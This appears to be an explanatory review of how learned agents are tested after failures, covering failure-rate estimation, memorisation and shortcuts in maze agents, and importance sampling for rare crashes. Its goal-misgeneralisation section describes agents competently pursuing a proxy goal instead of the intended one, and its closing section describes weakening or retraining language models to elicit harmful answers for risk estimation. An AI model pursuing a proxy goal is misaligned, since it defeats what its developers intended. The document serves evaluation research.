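# Robustness of learned agents to small changes in scenarios they once failed

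## What it means to pass a scenario and fail its neighbours

A learned agent is a computer program that acts in a real or simulated environment and whose behaviour comes from training rather than rules written by a programmer. Such agents park cars, keep simulated bodies upright, play Go and carry out software tasks. All of them fail in some situations, and developers often respond by training the agent further until it passes the case it failed. The agent may still fail when a parked car stands one space over, or when the road bends a few degrees more. Developers who build test suites out of past failures need to know how often this happens, because passing the old case may be little evidence that the agent can handle similar ones.

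### Policies, scenarios and failures

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, and it is now usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a number called the reward after each one, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. For example, Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, describe a simulated car park with twenty spaces, where the agent controls the throttle and steering of one car. At every time step, the agent loses reward in proportion to the car's distance from the target space. It gains a fixed bonus on arrival and receives a large penalty for hitting a parked car. Many robot policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations instead, and everything defined here applies to them as well.

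A scenario is the set of starting conditions and surroundings in which the agent runs. In the car park, it consists of the target space, the car's starting position and heading, and the list of occupied spaces. For a simulated walker, it is the starting positions and velocities of the joints, and for a simulated driver, the shape of the track. A failure condition determines whether each completed run passes or fails. A run fails if the car hits something or runs out of time, the walker falls, or the driver leaves the road. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) calls such a rule an "oracle", a term from software testing. Failure is separate from reward, since a car that parks slowly but within the time limit still passes, even though it earns less reward than a quicker one.

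A failing scenario is one in which some version of the agent has failed. A replay is another run of the agent in exactly that scenario. A variation is a known scenario with a small change.

### Changing the world or changing the picture of it

The subject here is small changes to the world an agent acts in, such as moving a parked car one space over. These changes may also change which actions are right. Much of the research on fragile neural networks instead concerns noise, where altering an image's pixels by amounts too small to notice flips the network's answer, even though the scene in front of the camera stays the same.

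In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) consider only changes that affect the surroundings alone, happen once before the run begins, and leave a state that could have been reached from the normal start. They test agents in the cooking game Overcooked, where a change means leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or putting onions in an empty pot. Anyone could make such a change without access to the agent, whereas tampering with what an agent senses generally requires access to it while it runs.

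An agent that tolerates one kind of change may not tolerate another. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten robot policies on LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The policies were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. One of them, π0, succeeded in 94.2% of the unaltered tasks, 79.4% with noise added to the images, and only 6.6% when the arm started from a different pose. Another, Nora, succeeded in 87.9% of the unaltered tasks, 17.6% with noise, and 41.1% with a different starting pose. π0 therefore ranks far above Nora under noise but below it when the starting pose changes.

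### The failure probability of one scenario

The same agent can pass a scenario on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, handle this by splitting whatever determines the outcome into two parts. The tester sets the initial condition x. Everything else that varies, in the agent or in its environment, goes into a random quantity Z that the tester neither controls nor observes. Write c(x, Z) = 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. For a fixed policy, the failure probability of scenario x is then

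F(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1).

The agent never fails scenario x if F(x) is 0 and always fails it if F(x) is 1. For values in between, the outcome of a single replay is random, with probability F(x) of failure. The phrase "for a fixed policy" matters because retraining produces a new policy with a new F. Scenarios the agent once failed may now pass, and scenarios it once passed may now fail, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *DreamTest* when they reran recorded parking scenarios with the finished agent.

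Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, trace the randomness in a simulated wheeled robot to the physics engine, floating-point arithmetic, event scheduling and delays in messages between software components. In a robot arm, the source was mainly the policy, which turns randomly sampled noise into movements. Repeated runs are the obvious remedy. Biagiola and Tonella ran each walking and driving scenario ten times and counted it as a failure if the agent failed in more than half of the runs. This rule is sensible for finding clear failures, but it is lenient, since a scenario with F(x) = 0.4 would pass about five times in six.

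Testers also have some freedom to choose where x stops and Z begins, and they can be badly misled if they leave something out of x. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes a robot policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from a fixed set of starting conditions, but in 0 of 8 from the same conditions after a reorganisation of the lab. If the true success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. So something had very probably changed that nobody had recorded as part of the scenario.

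### The failure rate of a neighbourhood

F describes one scenario at a time. To describe the scenarios around it, choose a distance measure d, a radius r, and a method q for drawing variations at random. The neighbourhood of x is the set of variations x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r, and the neighbourhood failure rate is the average of F over draws from it:

R(x, r) = E[F(x′)], where q draws x′ from the neighbourhood of x.

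The nearest established definition comes from work on image classifiers. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines the probabilistic robustness of an input as the expected share of randomly perturbed copies, within a given radius, that receive the same label as the original. The neighbourhood failure rate is the counterpart for agents. It uses the failure condition instead of a change of label, because an agent may have to change its actions to succeed in the new scenario.

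Zhao contrasts this average with the worst-case question of whether any input within the radius fails. That question is natural when somebody is attacking the system, and Wang and Liu ask it when they search for the few misplaced onions that do the most damage. It is too coarse for judging a repair, because the answer is the same whether 1% or 92% of the neighbourhood still fails.

### An invented example: braking for an obstacle

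In a hypothetical case, a driving agent travels at a fixed speed and an obstacle appears some distance ahead. The agent stops in time at every distance between 10 and 30 metres except from 18 to 23 metres, where it always hits the obstacle. Its developers retrain it on their only recorded crash, which happened at 20 metres. The agent now stops in time from 19.8 to 20.2 metres but still crashes at the other distances between 18 and 23 metres.

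The replay at 20 metres now passes, but the repair covers only 0.4 metres of the 5-metre range that used to fail. The agent still crashes in the other 4.6 metres, so if a tester draws distances uniformly from the old failing range, 92% of the draws end in a crash.

That range is not centred on the recorded case, and a tester who has seen only one crash would not know where it ends. They would more likely draw uniformly from an interval centred on 20 metres, and the result would then depend heavily on the interval's width.

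| Distances drawn | Failure rate before retraining | Failure rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 19.8 to 20.2 m (radius 0.2 m) | 100% | 0% |
| 19 to 21 m (radius 1 m) | 100% | 80% |
| 18 to 22 m (radius 2 m) | 100% | 90% |
| 17 to 23 m (radius 3 m) | 83% | 77% |
| 10 to 30 m (radius 10 m) | 25% | 23% |

All the rows are correct and describe the same two policies, yet the repair looks complete at the smallest radius and seems to have almost no effect at the largest. A neighbourhood failure rate therefore means very little without its radius.

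### What the rate depends on

Metres suit the braking example because only one number varies. Most scenarios have several parts in different units, so someone has to decide how to weigh changes in one part against changes in another. In the car park example, Biagiola and Tonella describe turning the car's starting heading by half a circle, so that it faces away from its target, as the kind of change that could make an agent fail again in a scenario it has since learned to pass. This alters only one entry out of four, the fewest possible, but it is the largest possible turn in degrees. Wang and Liu count edits, so two misplaced onions are at distance two. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) measures how far the objects have moved, in centimetres. After shifts of 5 centimetres, a policy that had imitated 50 demonstrations succeeded in 79.3% of runs on average,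 and one that had started from a single demonstration and continued with reinforcement learning succeeded in 63.6%. Larger shifts widened the gap, so the radius also affects how two policies compare.

The way the tester draws the neighbours matters just as much. If the radius in the braking example stays at 1 metre but the distances are drawn from a bell curve around 20 metres with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, about 95% of the draws land inside the repaired strip, and the failure rate falls from 80% to roughly 5%. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its robot policy succeeds in 99.4% of the standard LIBERO tasks, in 94.6% of the variations in LIBERO-Plus, and in 63.2% of those in LIBERO-PRO, a rival set that changes objects, starting states and instructions. These are variations on standard tasks, not on repaired failures, so they don't measure the effect of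 retraining, but they show that the same policy can have a failure rate of about 5% or about 37%, depending on who chose the neighbours.

An average score across several kinds of variation can hide total failure on some of them. *RageVLA* (2026) points out that an older policy, OpenVLA, has an overall LIBERO-PRO score of 0.52 even though it solved none of the tests in which objects had moved or the task had changed.

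A variation should count only if it is valid and solvable. A valid scenario obeys the rules of the environment; in the car park, for example, no parked vehicle may occupy the target space. A solvable scenario is one in which some sequence of actions succeeds. As Betten and colleagues note, failing an unsolvable scenario gives no information about the quality of the policy. They check for solvability by running several policies and keeping only the tests that at least one passes. A pass proves that a test is solvable, but a test that every policy fails may be solvable too, because the policies may share a weakness. In that case, the check throws out hard but fair tests and makes the agents look better than they are.

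The braking example needs no such check. The agent stops for an obstacle at 17 metres, and at the same speed it has more room to stop for one farther away. The whole range from 18 to 23 metres is therefore solvable, and the remaining crashes are due to the agent.

### Four possible explanations

If a real agent passes the replay but fails many of the variations, there are at least four possible explanations, and more than one may apply to the same agent.

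An agent that passes a scenario but fails its neighbours may have memorised the scenario. Retraining has then taught it a series of actions that works only when the scene recurs almost exactly. Uesato and colleagues mention this possibility, warning that an agent may learn to handle the instances it trained on while still failing on others.

The retrained agent may instead have learned a shortcut, a cue that coincided with success in training but is irrelevant to the task. If a lamp post stood beside the obstacle in the recording, the agent might brake for lamp posts. It would then pass variations that keep the lamp post and fail those that remove it.

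Retraining may also have moved the failing region. The adjustments that make a network brake at 20 metres also affect its output at other distances, so an agent that now stops at every distance between 18 and 23 metres might crash between 25 and 29, where it used to be safe. Tests confined to the old failing range would miss those crashes.

The agent may also have passed by luck, without retraining having fixed anything. In an environment with some randomness, an agent with F(x) = 0.5 passes a single replay half the time, but it would pass ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

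## Maze agents that memorise layouts or learn shortcuts

Mazes are convenient for studying memorisation and shortcuts because a program can generate thousands of them and check that each is solvable, and a researcher can move one object without changing anything else. Much of the early evidence comes from three maze experiments published between 2018 and 2022. Their main results come from testing agents on mazes they had not trained on, rather than retraining agents after a failure, so they are more informative about why agents are fragile than about how robust a fix is.

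### Agents that memorised their training mazes

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a grid maze containing five objects. Two objects add a point each, two take away a point each, and a key worth 0.1 ends the run, so the best possible score is 2.1. An agent that hasn't taken the key within 200 steps loses a point. The easiest mazes are empty rooms of 9 by 9 squares, and the hardest are 13 by 13 with internal walls that form tunnels. Each maze has a level number that fixes its layout, so the researchers could train on some levels and test on others from the same generator.

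They trained separate agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels. In a second version of the experiment, they randomised the rewards by reversing the sign of each object's reward with a probability of one half in every training level. The signs stayed the same whenever a level was repeated. An object's appearance then gave no clue to its value, so an agent could score well only by recognising the level and remembering which objects to take. The table gives average scores in the empty rooms for the three best agents in each group.

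| Training levels | Normal rewards: training levels | Normal rewards: new levels | Random rewards: training levels | Random rewards: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, all four groups of agents scored perfectly in training, but their scores on new levels ranged from below zero to perfect. Replaying the training levels would not have distinguished them. With random rewards, the networks memorised 1,000 levels almost completely. At 10,000 levels they began to run out of capacity but still averaged 1.2, whereas an untrained agent scores below zero.

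A network that can memorise doesn't always do so. Zhang and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of an image, with multilayer perceptrons, which learn separate connections for each position. After training on 1,000 normal levels, both scored 2.1 on those levels, but the convolutional networks scored 2.0 on new ones and the perceptrons only 1.6. Shared filters suit these levels because a diamond has the same value wherever it lies. Larger convolutional networks could memorise random rewards about as well as the perceptrons, but still did better on new normal levels.

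These experiments are strong evidence that memorisation happens, but they apply only partly to agents retrained to fix a failure. The agents trained on ten levels had never seen anything else, whereas a driving agent retrained on one crash has usually trained on a lot of other driving. It may keep its general skills while memorising its response to that one crash, and these experiments did not test that combination.

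### Why added randomness did not expose them

Video game researchers already knew that a program could exploit a game with no randomness by finding a winning list of moves and repeating it without looking at the screen. One such program, Brute, had beaten the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Testers responded by adding randomness. With "sticky actions", the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous move instead of carrying out the one it chose. With random starts, the agent begins somewhere else in the same level. Sticky actions expose Brute's reliance on a fixed list, because one unexpected repeat can put the remaining moves out of step with the game.

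Zhang and colleagues tried sticky actions, which randomly repeat an agent's previous move, and random starts, both during training and as tests of agents trained without them. Training with these techniques raised scores on new mazes slightly, but agents could still fit random rewards almost perfectly. As tests, the techniques did not detect most of the overfitting. Agents that did badly on new mazes still scored well in their training mazes when a quarter of their moves were sticky, and in the empty rooms they also coped with random starts.

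The reason is that a neural network, unlike Brute, chooses each move from the current picture of the maze. If a sticky action pushes the agent one square off its usual route, the new picture closely resembles one it has learned to respond to, so it still makes a suitable move. Zhang and colleagues call this a "soft" lookup table. They followed one agent that had trained on ten tunnel mazes. In a training maze, sticky actions knocked it off course, but it corrected itself and still earned the full reward. When it started from a distant square of that maze, it wandered until time ran out. In a new maze, it never left the corner where it began.

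Random starting positions revealed that agent's memorisation but would not have revealed it in others. Agents trained on many levels with random rewards had learned to navigate and had memorised only which objects to take, so they could still use what they had memorised when started elsewhere in a known level.

Replaying a failing scenario repeatedly has the same limit. Sticky actions add randomness to Z, the part of a run outside the tester's control, but do not change the maze x. Repeated replays can therefore rule out a lucky pass but not memorisation, which testers can detect by measuring the agent's failure probability F(x′) on other mazes x′. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping separate training and test levels even when the environment is noisy.

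### Searching for mazes that an agent fails

A random sample of separate test levels may contain none of the mazes an agent finds hardest. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for such mazes. Their agents moved through generated three-dimensional mazes with a first-person view, and on average did as well as humans. Ruderman presented the work in 2019 at a workshop on safe machine learning, where adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) were the largest topic. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, counted 14 papers on them among the 35 accepted, and noted a call from Ian Goodfellow, one of the speakers, to look beyond small changes to an input. Altering a maze's walls changes the agent's environment, not just its input, and often changes the correct route.

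Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, describe the method as derivative-free optimisation, which here means a search guided only by the agent's results. No formula gives the effect of moving a wall on the agent's reward, so the search has to try it. A local search of this type works as follows:

1. Start with a maze and make several copies, each with a small change to its walls.
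2. Run the agent several times in each copy and average the reward.
3. Keep the copy with the lowest average and make new changes to it.
4. Repeat until the agent almost always fails or the budget runs out.

Small edits add up over many rounds, so the final maze can differ greatly from the first even if each step moved a single wall. A failure at the end of the search therefore gives little evidence about how the agent handles mazes close to the starting one. The search also tests only the worst case, whether there is any maze the agent fails, and does not measure a failure rate.

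Random sampling almost never found a maze where the agent was likely to fail, but the search found mazes where the probability of failure was close to 1. Kohli and colleagues add that many of these mazes stayed just as hard after the researchers removed a lot of the walls. The agent still could not find the goal in these simpler mazes, so long or complicated routes can't explain the failures.

Luck can't explain these failures either, when the agent fails nearly every run. Memorisation of the kind Zhang and colleagues found is also unlikely to fully explain them, because these agents handled most mazes well. The best clue is that the failures carried over to other agents, including some with very different network architectures, so the cause is probably something the agents had in common. The obvious candidate is the distribution of mazes in training. The agents may all have learned a shortcut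 that relies on some feature typical mazes share. Identifying that feature would take tests that change one thing at a time, because a list of failed mazes isn't enough.

The solvability check that Betten and colleagues use can give the wrong result when several agents share a weakness. This is easy to fix in a maze, because an ordinary route-finding program can show that a path exists. Parking and driving scenarios rarely allow such a simple check.

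Training on scenarios found by search can help, at least in a simpler game. In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019) gathered racetracks on which agents crashed more than half the time and trained new agents only on those tracks. The crash rate fell from 11% to 4%, and reward fell by 5% because the new agents drove more slowly. Slowing down is useful on almost any track, so memorised corners are unlikely to explain the result. But the researchers don't report searching again for tracks on which the new agents crash, and such a search might have found some.

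### The cheese in the upper right corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran a controlled test that can identify a shortcut. They used a maze game from Procgen, a collection of games that generate new levels automatically. The agent is a mouse that earns its reward by reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese normally lies at a random spot, but during training the researchers always put it in the upper right corner, while the walls still varied from maze to maze.

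In those training mazes, "go to the cheese" and "go to the upper right corner" require the same moves and earn the same reward. Training on them therefore cannot favour either goal, and which one the agent learns depends on which is easier for the network to learn. Moving the cheese elsewhere makes the two routes diverge at some junction, and the agent's turn there shows which goal it has learned. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

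It did so competently, and that distinguishes this result from the memorisation in the grid mazes. The ten-level agent was lost in a new maze, whereas the mouse found its way through new mazes to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and their definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that path under a mixture of policies that each pursue some reward, and p_dev(τ) its probability under a mixture of policies with no particular aim. An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its paths,

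p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

The agent earns little of the intended reward, but its movements look more goal-directed than aimless.

The paper names two preconditions. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn general skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions. Second, a substitute goal must coincide with the intended one in training and differ from it later. Varying the walls met the first condition, but the second still held because the cheese never moved during training. A developer who repairs a failure by training on many variations can run into the same problem if all the variations keep the feature that the agent has learned to use.

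Varying the goal's location during training helps, though sometimes only with a lot of variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right of the maze, agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Less variation was needed in CoinRun, a platform game. Agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level tended to run past it when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made this much less common. Even agents trained without any such levels missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so they had not learned to ignore it completely.

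Agents can also learn shortcuts based on features other than location. In another version of the maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Either colour or shape could have identified the goal in training, so whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designers wanted.

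Monte M later plotted results from 10,000 random mazes for a policy trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 block at the upper right. The policy found the cheese reliably inside that block, but its chances of finding it outside clearly depended on how far from the block it lay. The neighbourhood failure rate grows with the radius, so a tester who moved the cheese by only a square or two could have missed the problem.

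In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training sets in which a few mazes distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from that of reaching the corner. If the cheese lies away from the corner in one maze out of a thousand, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most about a thousandth of its average reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it. They instead select mazes by regret, the gap between the reward an agent earns and the most it could have earned. This agent's regret is high in those rare mazes, so they come up more often in training. The method still depends on the generator being able to produce such mazes, because an agent that always goes to the corner has no regret if the cheese is always there.

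Similar shortcuts appear in systems that never trained on a maze reward. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) tested models that solve a maze by generating a video of the solution. In mazes with a decoy, the models took what looked like the direct route to the goal, even when the correct path was short enough for them to plan. They were also erratic, failing 40% of attempts on the easiest mazes, so one failed video is poor evidence of a shortcut.

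### Mazes that could never have occurred in training

Some of these tests are open to the obvious objection that the agents faced mazes their training could not have produced. The mouse trained with the cheese always in the corner did fail to reach the cheese in test mazes that were all solvable. But its training gave it no information about whether its designers meant it to reach the cheese or the corner, so the objection is largely right that the fault lies in the choice of training mazes more than in the learning method.

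The objection doesn't apply to the results of Zhang and colleagues, who drew training and test levels from the same generator. It is also weaker for the mice trained with the cheese at varying positions within a small region. Some of their training mazes had the cheese away from the exact corner, yet they still relied on location.

It has more force against the mazes that Ruderman and colleagues found by search, especially once walls have been removed. A generator that fills its mazes with walls may almost never produce one that is nearly empty. Suppose one type of maze appears once in 100,000 draws and the agent always fails it. If all the agent's mazes come from that generator, fixing the failure would lower the overall failure rate by only 0.001 percentage points. Kohli and colleagues reply that in safety-critical uses a single mistake can do so much harm that even very small failure probabilities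 are unacceptable. The mazes an agent meets in use may also differ from those its training generator produces, in which case the one-in-100,000 figure no longer applies.

A tester can record whether the training generator could have produced each variation. If the agent fails on mazes within the generator's range, it did not learn what its training offered, and more practice on such mazes may be enough. If all the failures lie outside that range, the generator has to change, because more of its mazes would still put the cheese in the corner.

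## Walking and driving agents: using the failures of weaker versions

Ruderman and colleagues could search for hard mazes because small changes to the walls raised or lowered the agent's average reward. Such a search has nothing to guide it when every run simply passes or fails and the agent fails once in 100,000 runs, because nearly every change produces another pass. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tried guiding the search with failures that weaker versions of the same agent had produced during training.

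### How random testing misses rare failures

If an agent fails with probability p per run, the chance that n random runs all pass is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). After 1/p runs, a tester still has a 37% chance of having seen no failure, and needs about 3/p runs to cut that chance to 5%.

Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. One drove a car in the racing simulator TORCS and failed if it hit a wall. Twelve numbers set the shape of each track. The other kept a simulated human body standing and failed if its head dropped below 70 centimetres. Its scenarios were starting poses. The researchers had collected about 60 million of them from runs in which a separately trained agent stayed upright, so the poses were solvable.

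The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 runs. A tester would need about 330,000 random runs, more than in the agent's entire training, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall. A tester who stopped at 10,000 runs would see no fall about nine times out of ten.

### Learning from earlier versions

The method relies on a failure predictor f, a small network that estimates the probability that the agent will fail in a given scenario. It is a surrogate model, meaning a cheap substitute for running the agent, and Biagiola and Tonella later built a search tool around one. Training f on the final agent's own failures would be impractical, since collecting 300 of them would take some 33 million runs. Earlier versions fail far more often, and their runs already exist as a by-product of training. The procedure is as follows:

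1. During training, record the starting conditions of each run, the version of the agent, and whether it failed.
2. Discard the earliest part of training, when the agent fails very often.
3. Train f to predict failure from the starting conditions and the version.
4. Draw 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at random and run the final agent only on the one that f rates most dangerous. Repeat with a new draw until the agent fails.

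The search draws all its candidates from the agent's ordinary distribution of tracks or poses, so each one is a scenario the agent could encounter.

The method assumes that different versions fail in related places. In the simplest case, the failure probability of version θ in scenario x is a product of two factors,

F(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

where g is the difficulty of the scenario and h is the weakness of the version. If an early version is 100 times weaker than the final one, the same number of runs yields 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The predictor can get h badly wrong without harm, because multiplying all its predictions by the same constant doesn't change which track looks most dangerous.

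Real agents fit this formula only roughly, and sometimes they may not fit it at all. Suppose early walkers fall when they start leaning backwards, and later training fixes this by teaching a quick backward step. If that step trips the walker whenever its feet start close together, the final agent has a fault that no earlier version had, and f will probably rate those poses as safe. A change to the network's design or the robot's sensors between versions could have the same effect. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient when the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones, but it worked well for both their agents.

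### Finding a single failure

The researchers compared the predictor with random testing and with replaying the scenarios the agent had failed during training, starting with the most recent. The table gives the expected number of runs to find one failure, for the median agent of five.

| How the tester chooses scenarios | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replays of training failures | No failures found | 10,000 |
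| Failure predictor | 5 | 33 |

For the median agent, the predictor needed 198 times fewer runs than random testing in driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The speedup was smaller because the predictor takes time to train. Random testing took 77 hours to find a fall, while the predictor took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, which is 61 times faster overall.

The replays resemble a regression test, which developers rerun on each new version to check that an old fault has not returned. Four of the five humanoid agents fell again from one of their old failing poses, while the fifth passed all its replays. For the median agent, testing these poses produced a fall about eleven times faster than testing random ones. The predictor, which had learned from the same kind of training record, still needed at most 56 runs on average to make each of the five agents fall. Passing its replays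 was therefore poor evidence that the fifth agent could handle similar poses.

The driving replays are much less informative. The drivers had trained on sharper turns than the test tracks contained, and fewer than 20 of the recorded failing tracks could have come up in testing.

Memorisation seems unlikely to explain the fifth humanoid's result, since an agent that trains for fewer than 300,000 runs on a pool of 60 million poses rarely starts from the same pose twice. Luck is more plausible, because training added random noise to the agent's movements, and some of the recorded falls may have been due more to the noise than to the pose. Even from the poses the predictor rated worst, the median agent fell only about once in 33 runs. If each of those poses carries a risk of about 3%, an agent would pass a single replay of any one of them 97% of the time without having learned anything. Alternatively,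 a few of the poses may always cause a fall and the rest never do. The published averages are consistent with either case.

### Estimating how often the agent fails

One failure proves that the agent can fail but not how often it does. The overall failure rate μ is the average of F(x) over scenarios as they occur in ordinary use, where scenario x has probability p(x). A tester who wants to see more failures can draw scenarios from another distribution q that favours dangerous ones, and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If c_i is 1 when run i fails and 0 when it passes, the estimate from n runs is

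μ̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(x_i) · c_i, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The weight w(x) makes a failure count for less if the tester chose its scenario more often than it normally occurs. On average, scenario x contributes q(x) · F(x) · p(x)/q(x) to the estimate. The two q(x) cancel, leaving p(x) · F(x), and summing this over all scenarios gives μ. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any q that gives a nonzero probability to every scenario in which the agent can fail.

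In an invented example, 1 track in 1,000 has a hairpin bend. The agent crashes in 10% of its runs on hairpin tracks and never crashes elsewhere, so its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester runs 500 hairpin tracks and 500 others and sees 50 crashes. The raw crash rate is 5%, which is 500 times too high. Hairpin tracks make up 0.5 of the test but 0.001 of ordinary use, so the tester weights each crash by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is then 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, the correct rate. A thousand random runs would most likely have produced no crashes, and it would take more than half a million to match the precision of the weighted test.

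If the agent also crashes once in 10,000 runs on the tracks without hairpins, the true rate doubles to about 0.0002. But about 95% of the time, the 500 ordinary runs will contain no crash, and the estimate will stay near 0.0001, half the true value. In most of the remaining cases, they will contain one crash, which has a weight of almost 2 and raises the estimate to about 0.0021, roughly ten times the true value. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but a tester who runs the test once will probably underestimate the risk and see no sign of the error.

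Uesato and colleagues use their predictor f to define q, drawing a scenario x at random and keeping it with probability √f(x). They prove that the square root gives the smallest possible variance when f is accurate. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the driving agent, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These reductions, 14-fold and 34-fold, are far smaller than those for finding one failure, because a reliable estimate has to sample all the important weak spots.

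The main danger is that the predictor rates a risky region as safe. Uesato and colleagues argue that a predictor trained on weaker agents will usually overestimate risk, and their humanoid predictor also assigns higher risk to poses unlike any it has seen. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes another safeguard, drawing a fixed share of the tests from the ordinary distribution, which keeps the weights bounded. This limits how much one surprising failure can distort the estimate, but it doesn't make such failures easier to find. In the hairpin example, the even split already keeps every weight below 2, yet most tests still miss the crashes on ordinary tracks.

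### Choosing between versions

Better estimates can change which agent a developer releases. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of the humanoid agent during training and tried to pick the most reliable. With random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the tester had no basis for choosing between them. Over five repetitions, the median failure rate was one fall in 30,000 runs for the version chosen with random testing and one in 100,000 for the version chosen with the predictor.

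The last version from training fell once in 50,000 runs, so choosing a version by random testing was worse than taking the newest one untested. Reliability also fluctuated during training, so a newer version may fail more often than an older one, even if nobody has seen it fail.

### Counting failures in hard scenarios

The raw crash rate in hostile tests can be far higher than the rate in ordinary driving. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated cars around a self-driving car to make hostile moves at selected moments and otherwise drive as people do. The self-driving car crashed about once in 310 tests in this traffic, and about once in 6.3 million in ordinary simulated traffic, with each test covering 400 metres of motorway. The raw rates differ by a factor of about 20,000, but once the hostile-traffic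 results were weighted, they agreed with the ordinary rate. The hostile traffic needed about 91,000 tests to reach the precision that ordinary traffic reached in 190 million.

To make this correction, the tester must know how likely each scenario was to enter the test and how likely it is in ordinary use. Testers usually don't know either probability for a suite of past failures, because developers add scenarios when something goes wrong rather than sampling them with known probabilities. A new version's score on the suite can show that it handles more of those cases than the old version did, but without those probabilities, reweighting can't turn the score into a failure rate.

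### When a run can come close to failing

A pass or fail result doesn't show how close the agent came to failing. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a graded safety score, such as a rocket's distance from the centre of its landing pad. This lets a tester break one rare event into several more common ones. If one landing in ten misses by more than 5 metres, one in ten of those misses by more than 10, and one in ten of those by more than 15, then one landing in a thousand misses by more than 15 metres. The tester can estimate each step from a modest number of runs. The paper's method replaces these fixed thresholds with a gradual shift towards dangerous scenarios, and uses the slope of the safety score to decide where to look next. It doesn't need weaker versions of the agent, but it does need a score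 that gets worse as failure approaches.

Sinha and colleagues applied their rare-event method to a car that must climb out of a valley. Earlier researchers had proved that the car's neural network controller would reach a required score from every starting position within a certain range if the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting velocity, which the proof did not cover, the controller fell short about 1.6 times in 100,000 runs. The failing region was so irregular that a rival rare-event method and a simplified version of their own method both did worse than random testing.

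They also compared two racing agents with almost identical average rewards, 903 and 899. But one had a catastrophically low score about 2.5 times in 100,000 runs, and the other slightly less than once.

Many systems face danger throughout a run. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) lets the sampling depend on the system's current state. On four systems, this gave more accurate estimates of failure probability than random testing and standard importance sampling.

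### Deliberately weakened language models

Researchers can weaken a language model on purpose, so they don't need a record of its earlier versions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They collect answers from the altered model and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than questioning the original model directly. Here the weakened model produces the failures, whereas the weaker walkers and drivers only helped to choose scenarios for testing the final agent.

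The estimates also show that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A low failure probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence about similar wordings.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain a copy of the model to produce the rare event and need no examples of it. For some events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this was on average over 800 times more efficient than random sampling. But the estimates are rough. With 128 samples per estimate on a small model, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

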